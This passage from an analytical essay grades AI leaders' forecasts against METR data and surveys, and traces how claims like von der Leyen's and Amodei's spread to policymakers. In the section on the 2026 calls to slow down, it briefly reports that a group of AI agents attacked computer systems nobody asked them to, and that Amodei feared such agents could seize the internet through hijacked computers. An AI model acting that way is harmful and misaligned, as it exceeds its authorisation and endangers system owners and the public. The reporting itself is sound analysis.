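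50 minutes × 2^(10/7) ≈ 135 minutes

METR originally estimated a time horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of 2025, so the trend line was too low by a factor of about two. If a mid-level engineer should be able to handle a task of at least 40 hours, Zuckerberg's forecast was too high by a factor of about eight.

The trend line did worse later. By November 2026 it would have reached less than seven hours, far below a working week. Cotra's guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026 had the same weakness. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she saw an 80% chance that the figure would be less than about 40. A month later she raised her guess to over 100. The working-week tasks in METR's November update fall between her two guesses, though METR had changed the test by then.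 Beating the trend line is a minimum standard for a forecaster, but the line can be badly wrong when progress is speeding up.

### Hits, misses and lateness

Most scorecards ignore how late a predicted event happened. The State of AI Report found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that within a year someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. This didn't happen within the year, but it did happen later.

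Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed predicted in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. On their preferred measure, which groups predictions by category, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Something they had expected to take 12 months would therefore take about 18 (12/0.65). By July 2026, newer data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%. How to average the predictions is also a matter of judgment, since counting each one separately would have given a mean of 75% from the start.

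The leaders' settled forecasts look very different under this kind of scoring. The table leaves out Schmidt because his deadline is unclear. The arrival dates are approximate, and those for agents and mid-level engineers depend on accepting the evidence from software work described above.

| Forecast | Months allowed | Months it took | Ratio | Hit or miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: smarter than any human | 21 | More than 32 | Over 1.5 | Miss |
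| Altman: agents join the workforce | 12 | About 16 | 1.3 | Miss |
| Zuckerberg: mid-level engineer | 12 | About 22 | 1.8 | Miss |
| Amodei: 90% of code (at Anthropic) | 6 | About 14 | 2.3 | Miss |
| Altman: new insights | 19 | 11 | 0.6 | Hit |
| Altman: research intern | 11 | 10 | 0.9 | Hit |

Only two of the six forecasts were hits, which is a poor record, but the leaders did fairly well when judged by how late their forecasts were. The median ratio of actual to predicted time is between 1.4 and 1.6, depending on when Musk's forecast comes true, so what the leaders expected in six months typically took about nine. That is within Todd's range, and their forecasts were far closer than those of the researchers who expected to wait until 2054 for a major result in mathematics.

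Both scores are open to dispute. Anyone who thinks AI still can't replace a mid-level engineer would count Zuckerberg's forecast as unfulfilled, which could raise the median to 1.8. Three of the six forecasts are also largely about programming, so they aren't independent tests. And a lateness score understates the error in forecasts that never come true, because it can only count them as late. Musk's ratio rises every month, but the method would never count his forecast as wrong.

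Which score matters more depends on the decision. A company that stopped hiring engineers in January 2025 because of Zuckerberg's forecast would have been short of staff for at least a year. The same forecast would have been useful to a student starting a four-year degree that month, if the student took from it only that programming was about to change a great deal.

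## How much does self-interest explain the errors?

Four of the six settled forecasts from current leaders ran late. An obvious explanation is that these people make money when others expect AI to improve quickly. Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI leaders gain from high expectations of AI.
2. People who gain from high expectations tend to overstate.
3. So listeners should discount what AI leaders say about progress.

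The first premise is mostly true. Barfield quotes Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, who says the companies made big investments that "have to pay off". In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The more investors believe that, the more they will pay for the shares. High expectations also attract recruits who want to work on something important, and they make lawmakers more willing to listen to the companies about what the rules should be.

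But high expectations can hurt a company too. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a poll of over 7,300 US adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Their overall attitude to AI scored 42 out of 100. A chief executive who says that AI will soon do most office work may please shareholders but alarm voters.

The second premise is a fair generalisation about people with something to sell, but others overstate AI's usefulness too. The open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up, although it had slowed them down. So an overstatement alone isn't evidence of self-interest.

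The conclusion doesn't specify how much to discount the leaders' forecasts or whose view to move towards. The published AI researchers who expected a Millennium Prize problem to hold out for decades were much further off than the leaders, whose predictions typically took about 50% longer to come true than they had said. The record supports lengthening the leaders' timelines by about half, but it doesn't justify dismissing their forecasts.

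Leaders also know things that outsiders don't, as Altman presumably did about o3 when he posted "there is no wall". But the people who know the most about unreleased models also have the most to gain from praising them, so it is hard for listeners to know how far to trust them.

### What an interested speaker can get across

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). One person knows something and another has to act on it. Talking carries no direct penalty, and the listener can't check what the speaker says. Economists call this cheap talk.

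Suppose an executive knows what percentage of a certain job AI will be able to do in three years. An investor knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and wants an estimate as close to the truth as possible. The executive wants the investor's estimate to be 10 points too high.

The executive can't convey an exact number to the investor. If the truth is 40 and the investor believes every figure, the executive will say 50. If the investor works this out and subtracts 10, the executive will say 60, and so on.

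A rough statement can still inform the investor. Suppose the executive calls the change "modest" if the true number is below 30 and "large" if it is above 30. An investor who hears "modest" guesses 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "large" guesses 65. If the truth is exactly 30, the executive would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it doesn't matter which word the executive uses. The executive does better with "modest" below 30 and with "large" above 30, and so has no reason to lie.

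The same reasoning gives the ranges below for other gaps between what the two people want. Each range must be wider than the one before it by four times the gap.

| How far above the truth the executive wants the estimate | Most ranges the investor can tell apart | The ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 10 points | 2 | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 0–100, so the investor learns nothing |

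The ranges get wider towards the top, so when a speaker gains from high numbers, a low number is more informative than a high one. This is a reason to take Google DeepMind seriously when it reports no significant acceleration of its research. The example is imperfect, though, because Google has set danger thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and a high figure might have obliged it to add safeguards.

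In Crawford and Sobel's model, the investor knows exactly what the executive wants, so the investor is never fooled on average. The model can explain why a self-interested speaker would be vague, as Altman was about AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks, though honest uncertainty would also explain that. It can't explain why anyone would be misled, because that requires some listeners to take the claims at face value.

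The cheap-talk model also fits some claims better than others. It doesn't fit claims about AI products already on sale, because anyone can test those products. It makes sense to discount statements about unreleased products or productivity inside a company more heavily, because listeners have little else to go on.

### Do the errors lean the way the speaker gains?

If each of the six settled forecasts were as likely to be early as late, four or more would still be late about 34% of the time (22 chances in 64), so six forecasts are too few to show a bias of this kind.

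Statements about existing models more clearly favor the speaker. OpenAI's launch score for o3, Meta's ranking for Llama 4 and Weil's post about the Erdős problems all made the speaker's product look better than it was. Some of this pattern reflects how the cases were found, because rivals and reporters rarely look for companies that have undersold themselves, as Altman did when he gave too low a figure for how fast prices were falling.

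If self-interest caused most of the errors, companies that depend on AI for their income should make larger errors than companies with other sources of income.

| Main source of income | Claims that were too high | Claims that were about right or too cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (Nvidia) | Huang's million-fold advance, if he meant chips | The same claim, if he meant training runs |
| AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Amodei on 90% of code; Altman on agents; Weil on the Erdős problems | Altman on prices, new insights and the research intern |
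| Advertising, software and cloud services (Meta, Microsoft) | Zuckerberg on mid-level engineers; Meta's ranking for Llama 4 | Nadella's six months, if he meant training compute; Scott on AI-written code |

No such pattern appears. In proportion to the time each forecast allowed, Zuckerberg's was later than Altman's forecast about agents but less late than Amodei's about code. Meta earns its money from advertising, yet its claim about Llama 4's ranking was among the most misleading. Meta is an imperfect comparison, though, because it also has to persuade shareholders that its AI spending is worthwhile.

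Suleyman allows a slightly better comparison because he has made similar claims in two jobs. His 2023 forecast about the size of training runs, made at a start-up that needed investors' money, was about 40 times too high. His newer forecast, made at Microsoft, is reasonable if it includes better algorithms. But he also gave his inflated trillion-fold figure at Microsoft, so his tendency to cite large numbers seems to have continued after he changed employers.

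### Do the people inside believe it?

If leaders were exaggerating on purpose, their own staff ought to be more skeptical than the leaders sound in speeches. Anthropic published some evidence on this in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compares the company's staff with the American public.

According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the work, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online in August 2026, and 1,334 Anthropic employees from all departments answered an internal poll the same month. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed sharply about the future.

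| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The public's 39% excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of respondents, depending on the question. As a share of all adults, the figure would be between 31% and 34%. The staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions.

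The staff's answers suggest that optimism at Anthropic is sincere and goes well beyond the chief executive. But the answers don't show that staff share the company's official forecast that AI will match Nobel winners in most disciplines by early 2027. A single Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is a much easier target, and 9% of the staff who answered doubted even that.

A group of sincere people can still share the same error. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to go and work for an AI company. For this alone to explain the gap between 39% and 91%, a believer would have to be about 16 times as likely as a non-believer to join Anthropic's staff. That is conceivable, since the staff chose to work on AI. But they also use the newest models every day, and Sacher and colleagues think this difference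 in experience matters. Many employees presumably own shares too, so they have a financial stake in the progress they predict.

The gap extends beyond Anthropic. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, which has surveyed both US adults and AI experts, told Wiblin that the difference between a wary public and optimistic insiders is "night and day".

Public opinion can move quickly, though. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes solution that month, and several AI leaders had called for a slowdown, so it is hard to tell why people changed their minds.

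Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts to do so. The question was about power rather than honesty, so a respondent could believe a company's forecasts and still not want the company in charge.

### The calls to slow down

In 2026 several leaders called for slower AI development, which looks bad for business. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged companies to improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday, 12 September. Altman agreed with Amodei, and Hassabis and Musk backed the direction of the plan.

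Amodei gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

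There is good evidence that people inside the companies share the alarm. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. The leaders' interest in regulation also wasn't sudden. By July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan that included independent testing, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

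David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, doesn't accept this account. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he responded to the September calls by saying the companies were free to slow down on their own. He accused them of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, "so you can form a cartel". When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

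His argument is about fixed costs. If safety tests and audits cost every developer $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion and 50% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. The large company might therefore welcome the rule even if it thought the tests were useless. The argument is weaker if small developers are exempt.

Karpf takes a position between these two. He thinks Amodei is genuinely worried, but "not worried enough to delay going public." He also thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the kind of testing it wants the government to require of its competitors.

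Crawford and Sobel distinguish between statements that require a sacrifice from the speaker and statements that don't. Asking everyone to slow down requires little sacrifice. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". At a Salesforce conference that month, he said that the AI now in use delivered only 5% to 10% of its potential value, so its spread could continue during a slowdown (정, 2026, *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*). These points make the proposal more practical but weaker evidence of sincerity.

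A company gives up more when it slows down on its own. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's capabilities index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, or roughly a fifth of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra. That is a real loss, but one a leading company can bear. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says that Anthropic has given up revenue or parts of its lead many times before.

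The other signatories' motives are harder to judge, because one can invent a selfish motive for each. Google could pay for any amount of testing out of its other income, and Musk's company would gain if the leaders slowed down while it caught up. In March 2025, Kersting had already described warnings about AI's dangers as a sales pitch, and Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei read as "a positioning statement". If both optimism and alarm count as marketing, no statement by a leader could be evidence against the self-interest explanation.

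Huang opposes the slowdown, and his motives deserve the same suspicion, since Nvidia sells the chips that a faster race would need. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes him as saying there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world, and reports that he didn't know the motives of those who warned of it. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reports that he wants development "as fast as we can", though he said in the same interview that companies shouldn't compromise safety. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that only weeks before, he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, reports that he later pressed Amodei about the warnings at the White House.

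So the leaders' policy positions match their commercial interests fairly well, better than their forecasting errors do, but that doesn't show who is right. It is more useful to check the underlying claim that AI has been advancing "drastically faster". METR's October assessment suggests that Amodei's description may well be fair for his own company, but Google's report of no significant acceleration makes it doubtful for the whole industry.

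### Three causes that look alike

When a prediction doesn't come true on time, outsiders can't tell from the miss alone whether the speaker was lying, too hopeful or wrong about how quickly people would use the technology.

Proving deliberate exaggeration would require something like an internal forecast that was lower than the public one, and none has come to light for the forecasts graded here. Among the claims about existing models, the Llama 4 ranking comes closest to a proven case, because someone at Meta must have known that people had voted on a different version. Weil's post looks more like carelessness, because he named a specific list of problems that any specialist could look up, so a lie would have been easy to expose.

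Sincere optimism explains most of the forecasts better than self-interest does. It fits the staff poll and the developers' misjudgments in METR's trial. Insiders may also generalise from their own unusual workplaces. Amodei's forecast was about code in general, but it came roughly true only at Anthropic and perhaps a few similar companies.

When a model could do the predicted work by the deadline but few people were using it that way, slow adoption is the most likely reason the forecast missed. This partly describes Amodei's forecast, since some Anthropic teams had fulfilled it by then but most of the industry had not. Slow adoption doesn't excuse Zuckerberg's or Musk's forecasts, because the capability itself was late.

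The same problem will come up again in 2030. When Sacher and colleagues put people's answers into an economic model, the median Anthropic employee's answers implied US economic growth of 17.1% that year, compared with 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. If growth turns out to be 5%, the staff might have been right about the models and wrong about how quickly everyone else would use them, but many people will conclude that they exaggerated what AI could do. Testing whether AI can do 75% of the staff's 2026 work would help distinguish between these explanations.

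## How do the claims reach the public and lawmakers?

Most people learn about AI progress from the news, while Anthropic's staff see it firsthand at work. By the time a claim reaches the public, a reporter has chosen whom to quote, an editor has written the headline, and other sites may have copied the quotes and headline. Politicians learn about AI in much the same way, then make claims of their own.

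### Who gets quoted

The best-known figures on AI news are from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, analysed eight months of coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government sources. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

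Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products and announcements, including running shoes and sex robots. Reporters covering a product will naturally talk to the company that makes it, so the figures are weaker evidence of who shaped the debate on AI progress than people often assume.

Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* covered only the New York Times, from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted in a sample of its AI articles, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, even though the Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement just before the period began. We can't conclude that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024, because the British researchers counted articles and the American ones counted people.

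The Times also accounts for only a small part of what Americans read about AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) lists the sources of 7,983 US articles on the risks of AI. The three largest sources, in order, were Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider, which together supplied 1,952 articles, or 24%. The Times supplied under 5%. Business publications write for investors and managers, who have good reason to care what Altman or Huang thinks, so I expect their articles to quote executives at least as often as the Times does, though I can't confirm that from the list of sources.

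*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American AI stories, though led by industry, put unusual weight on cautionary values. Much of that difference disappears after accounting for the generally negative tone of North American news, which extends to articles that aren't mainly about AI.

Not all press coverage of AI is favorable, but a cautionary story can still accept an industry forecast without questioning it. A story warning that AI will take readers' jobs by 2027 and one promising that it will make them rich by then can both rest on the same unchecked forecast by the same chief executive. A researcher who sorts articles by tone would put the two stories in opposite groups.

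None of these figures shows how often reporters test a claim before they print it. The British researchers came closest, when they found that journalists and commentators "rarely question" whether AI is the best solution to the problem at hand, but they attached no percentage to "rarely". Counting sources is also an imperfect substitute, because an industry source can be right and an academic can be wrong. Some people are both. Yann LeCun, for example, was a professor at New York University throughout his years as Meta's chief AI scientist. The Reuters Institute put the problem neatly in the title of a follow-up on academic sources, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*

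### Relaying a claim and checking it

Nielsen complains in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that reporting "often takes claims at face value". He quotes David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, who rated the media's reporting on AI about two out of ten.

Reporters can easily publish a doubtful claim without writing anything false by attributing it to the person who made it. If Hassabis says that AI will help people colonize the galaxy, then "Hassabis says AI will help people colonize the galaxy" is a true sentence. Wilkins (2025) did more or less this in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, an article for the technology site Futurism. The page's description calls the claim "extraordinary", but the headline has no such warning, and many people only see the headline.

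Reporters can't be expected to verify a forecast about 2030, and a powerful person's expectations are news even when they're wrong. Brennen noted in 2018 that media companies had been cutting specialist reporting on science and technology, so the reporter may have only an hour to write the story and no background in the field. But an hour is enough to ask what the speaker means by AGI, or to look up what they predicted two years earlier.

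Several reporters have gone further and consulted a source other than the person who made the claim. Fortune asked Anthropic for a company-wide figure when other outlets were applying Boris Cherny's 100% to everyone there. The Decoder and TechCrunch turned to Epoch AI for a second view of o3's score on FrontierMath.

Attempts to check the claims can also introduce errors. Tom's Hardware rightly asked whether Huang's claim of a million-fold advance referred to hardware or software, but then exaggerated the gain in Nvidia's chips by comparing figures for two different number formats.

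A newspaper with enough time and staff can produce its own figures. In October 2026 the New York Times published the amount of arithmetic needed to train each generation of OpenAI's GPT models. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, reports the first and last figures as 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for GPT-6 Astra. The second figure is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Training computation grew about 50 million-fold in eight years, or 9× a year, but much of that growth comes from starting with GPT-1, which was tiny even for its time. Readers who know both figures can see where the growth rate came from.

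### What happened to one sentence

Suleyman's claim about a trillion-fold increase changed as people copied it, beginning with a version under his own name. On his website, he wrote that *training compute* had grown a trillion-fold. MIT Technology Review published a shorter version of the essay the same day, 8 April 2026. Ten days later, an investment blog posted a long extract from *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (Suleyman, 2026), in which Suleyman writes instead that "the amount of training data that goes into frontier AI models" has grown a trillion times.

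Growth in training compute is very different from growth in training data, because compute depends on the size of the model as well as the amount of data. If models and their training data had each grown a million-fold, compute would have grown a trillion-fold. Someone who said the data had grown a trillion-fold would be exaggerating by a factor of a million.

The mistake is visible in the sentence itself, which measures the data in flops, a measure of calculation. Suleyman evidently meant "training compute", which he wrote again in a post on X. The blog probably didn't introduce the error, since two other summaries of the magazine's version also have "training data". Most likely, someone changed the phrase while shortening the essay and nobody noticed.

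The magazine's shorter version also changes a date. On his website, the sevenfold gain in the speed of Nvidia's chips takes four years, from 2020 to 2024. The magazine replaces 2024 with "today", so the same gain takes six years. This raises the doubling time from 1.4 years to 2.1, which is about the pace of Moore's Law, although the passage is meant to show that AI hardware has been improving much faster than that.

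Some changes improved the essay. On his website, Suleyman cites "research" for the claim that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. The magazine's version names Epoch AI as the source, so readers can look up the claim. It also adds Epoch AI's finding that training compute for frontier models has grown 5× a year since 2020.

Other copies lost more of the original claim. One summary, *Mustafa Suleyman: AI Development Won't Hit a Wall*, uses "training data" in its opening lines but "training compute" a little later. The rest of its headline gives the forecast as "1,000x Compute", without the word "effective", and a thousandfold rise in compute alone is far more than current trends would bring. *Mustafa Suleyman: AI Development Won't Hit a Wall Anytime Soon* keeps "training data" and the starting figure of 10¹⁴, but replaces the end figure with a joke about scientific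 notation, so readers can't calculate the growth from it. A Chinese site reposted Suleyman's message on X with an AI-written summary that also omits "effective", giving the forecast as another thousandfold increase in computing power by 2028.

Exponents are especially easy to lose when text is copied. If someone pastes the essay into a program that removes formatting, 10¹⁴ and 10²⁶ become 1014 and 1026, and a trillion-fold increase looks like a rise of about 1%.

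The errors don't look deliberate, and they don't all favor Suleyman. But anyone who tried to check the claim from one of these copies would have been checking something he never meant to say. Finding the earliest version before grading a claim helps avoid this, particularly if the claim contains a technical term that an editor might try to simplify.

### Von der Leyen and "already next year"

The best-documented case of executives' claims reaching a government began with a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, on 20 May 2025. She argued that the EU's next long-term budget should be more flexible. The EU had assigned 90% of the current one from the start, based on plans from 2019 and 2020. AI was her first example of how quickly such plans go out of date. When the EU negotiated that budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around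 2050." She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind this remark and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. It also named Amodei, Huang, Altman and Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science.

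In an open letter that the ICCL published on 10 November, the signatories asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement, evaluate companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. The letter had 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 within four days. The text, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), calls her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and describes the remarks she had relied on as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

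The letter names Amodei, Huang and Altman but doesn't mention Bengio, the staff or the literature, so readers who knew only the letter would have thought that the Commission had consulted nobody else. Leaving out Bengio matters because he doesn't sell an AI model, and he is the only person on the Commission's list whose inclusion counters the charge that it relied on marketing. The list is still open to that charge, since the other three run companies that gain from high expectations.

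The Commission defended itself by playing down von der Leyen's statement. A spokesperson quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

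This is a fair account of why AI was in the speech, but not of the sentence itself, in which von der Leyen used the words "we expect" and gave a date. She could have made the same case for a flexible budget by saying that experts disagreed about the date by decades.

At least one link in the Commission's answer to the ICCL came from ChatGPT, and the ICCL complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission replied that its staff use AI in their daily work but always with human oversight.

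The link suggests that someone was looking for supporting evidence while writing the answer, months after the speech. If so, the four executives it named may be the best defence the Commission could find afterwards, rather than people the speechwriter had read in May. The documents prove that the Commission used these executives' statements to justify the remark. It is only an inference that the statements led to the remark, but quite a plausible one, since Amodei and Altman had both been making similar predictions that winter.

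### The critics' copies

Von der Leyen's sentence also changed as people repeated it, and her critics made some of the changes. A week after the letter was published, Kris Shrishak of the ICCL, who had signed it, and Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin wrote in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that she had echoed executives' speculation about "AGI" and "superintelligence", although she had used neither word. Combs (2025) also attributes "superintelligence" to her in the headline, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, but the article quotes her correctly. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* stayed closer to the original.

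| Source | What AI was supposed to do |
|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's speech | "approach human reasoning" |
| RTÉ | "approach human reasoning" |
| CADE | be "nearing human reasoning" |
| MLex | "reach human-level reasoning" |
| Shrishak and Birhane | "AGI" and "superintelligence" |
| Combs's headline | "superintelligence" |

The first and last rows are very different, because a system can approach human reasoning and still fall short of it, whereas a superintelligence would far exceed it. An organisation that accuses a politician of repeating inflated claims should be careful not to exaggerate what she said.

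### Was she right?

Her sources and her forecast deserve separate grades.

The sourcing was poor, since independent views were readily available to officials in May 2025. Bengio had chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, published that January, which drew on experts nominated by 30 governments, the United Nations and the EU itself. There were also surveys of AI researchers, including one whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task had moved earlier by 13 years. That shift would have supported her general point that expectations had changed quickly, and her "around 2050" would have fitted such surveys reasonably well. The survey would not have supported "already next year", although "approach" is a lower standard than outperforming people at everything.

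Von der Leyen's forecast looks much better than its sources. I would count the mathematical results of 2026 and the week-long tasks in METR's November tests as approaching human reasoning in mathematics and programming. But models did much worse on open-ended work and on real tasks inside the companies, so I would call the forecast right for some kinds of reasoning but not for reasoning in general. A firmer verdict is impossible because she set no threshold.

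The signatories therefore had a good case against her evidence but a weaker one against her conclusion. CADE reports their view that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. By then, METR had published data showing that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Those data covered software tasks, and nobody could responsibly have used them to predict a date for human reasoning in general, but they did point in the direction that events took.

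The open letter also shows how a bad source can discredit a reasonable claim. Because the Commission cited three chief executives rather than METR or the safety report, critics could argue about the executives instead of the trend.

### Did the claims change European policy?

Shrishak and Birhane think the claims have reached European policymakers. Their main example is the AI Continent Action Plan, in which the European Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also cite the EU's aim of tripling its data center capacity in five to seven years, and a strategy under which organisations are asked to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make policy decisions. Their other example is the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said in a speech that machines now surpass human intelligence and endorsed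 Huang in the same speech.

The Commission published the AI Continent plan on 9 April 2025, six weeks before von der Leyen's speech, so the speech can't have influenced it. Executives' claims might have influenced both, but the plan's wording doesn't show whose claims, or whether the Commission would have wanted more data centers without them. Governments have other reasons to want data centers. For instance, they may want European companies to depend less on American suppliers, which would make sense even if AI stopped improving.

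Shrishak and Birhane also point to spending and environmental effects. The Commission's own generative AI project will cost about €7 million over three years, and it runs on cloud services for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. The €200 million is poor evidence about hype, because most of that period came before ChatGPT's release or shortly after it, and any large organisation needs cloud services. The environmental effects are more serious. Data centers used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and building more of them because of a mistaken forecast would be an expensive error. But that argument needs evidence that the forecast was the reason for building them.

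The budget speech's argument hardly depends on the claim about AI. Without the two sentences on AI, von der Leyen could still cite floods, wars and trade disputes to show that a budget fixed seven years ahead is too rigid. The speech is widely cited as proof of executives' influence, but while it is good evidence that their claims reached the top of the Commission, it is weak evidence that those claims affected any spending.

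By 2026 the Commission was also hearing from the companies directly. On 4 May the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that Anthropic had briefed Commission representatives on the cyber capabilities and risks of its Mythos preview, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. A private briefing can contain far more detail than an interview, but it is harder for outsiders to check because they cannot compare it with benchmark results.

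The Commission has people who could question such a briefing. Its AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It also has a panel of independent scientists, whose declarations of interest are public. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists Bengio as a member and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, made the point about optimists joining AI companies, so the panel probably knows where executives' confidence may come from. In April 2026 the AI Office also convened a separate forum of experts on frontier AI. Its members expect one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*.

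### A warning about jobs in the US Senate

Amodei's warning about job losses spread more widely in the United States than any other claim. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, led by Bernie Sanders, repeated the first part in a report called *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. The report also estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got that figure by asking ChatGPT to assess different occupations. Sanders used the claim to support his argument that AI companies threaten workers, not to help them sell anything. A company's opponents can be some of the most effective distributors of its forecasts.

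The second part of Amodei's warning reappeared a month later without his name. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Announcing the bill, Hawley said that "experts project" AI could drive unemployment up to 10–20% in the next five years. The numbers and the period match Amodei's, so he is very probably the source. But "experts" suggests several people with no stake in the matter, and listeners could not tell that the figure probably came from the head of an AI company.

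Hawley also kept only the later end of Amodei's range of one to five years. This makes the forecast slightly more cautious but removes the part that will be easiest to prove wrong.

Lawmakers clearly used Amodei's warning, since they repeated it, but it's much less clear whether they would have acted without it. Sanders had been campaigning against large companies for decades, and senators from both parties had other reasons to worry about AI and jobs. The bill is also a sensible response whether or not Amodei's claim is true, because it would collect data that could show whether AI is causing layoffs and doesn't assume that unemployment will reach 20%.

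So far there has been no large effect on overall employment. His forecast runs to May 2030 at the latest, and because he said "could", the absence of a large effect by then would not prove him wrong.

### Independent figures on the same route

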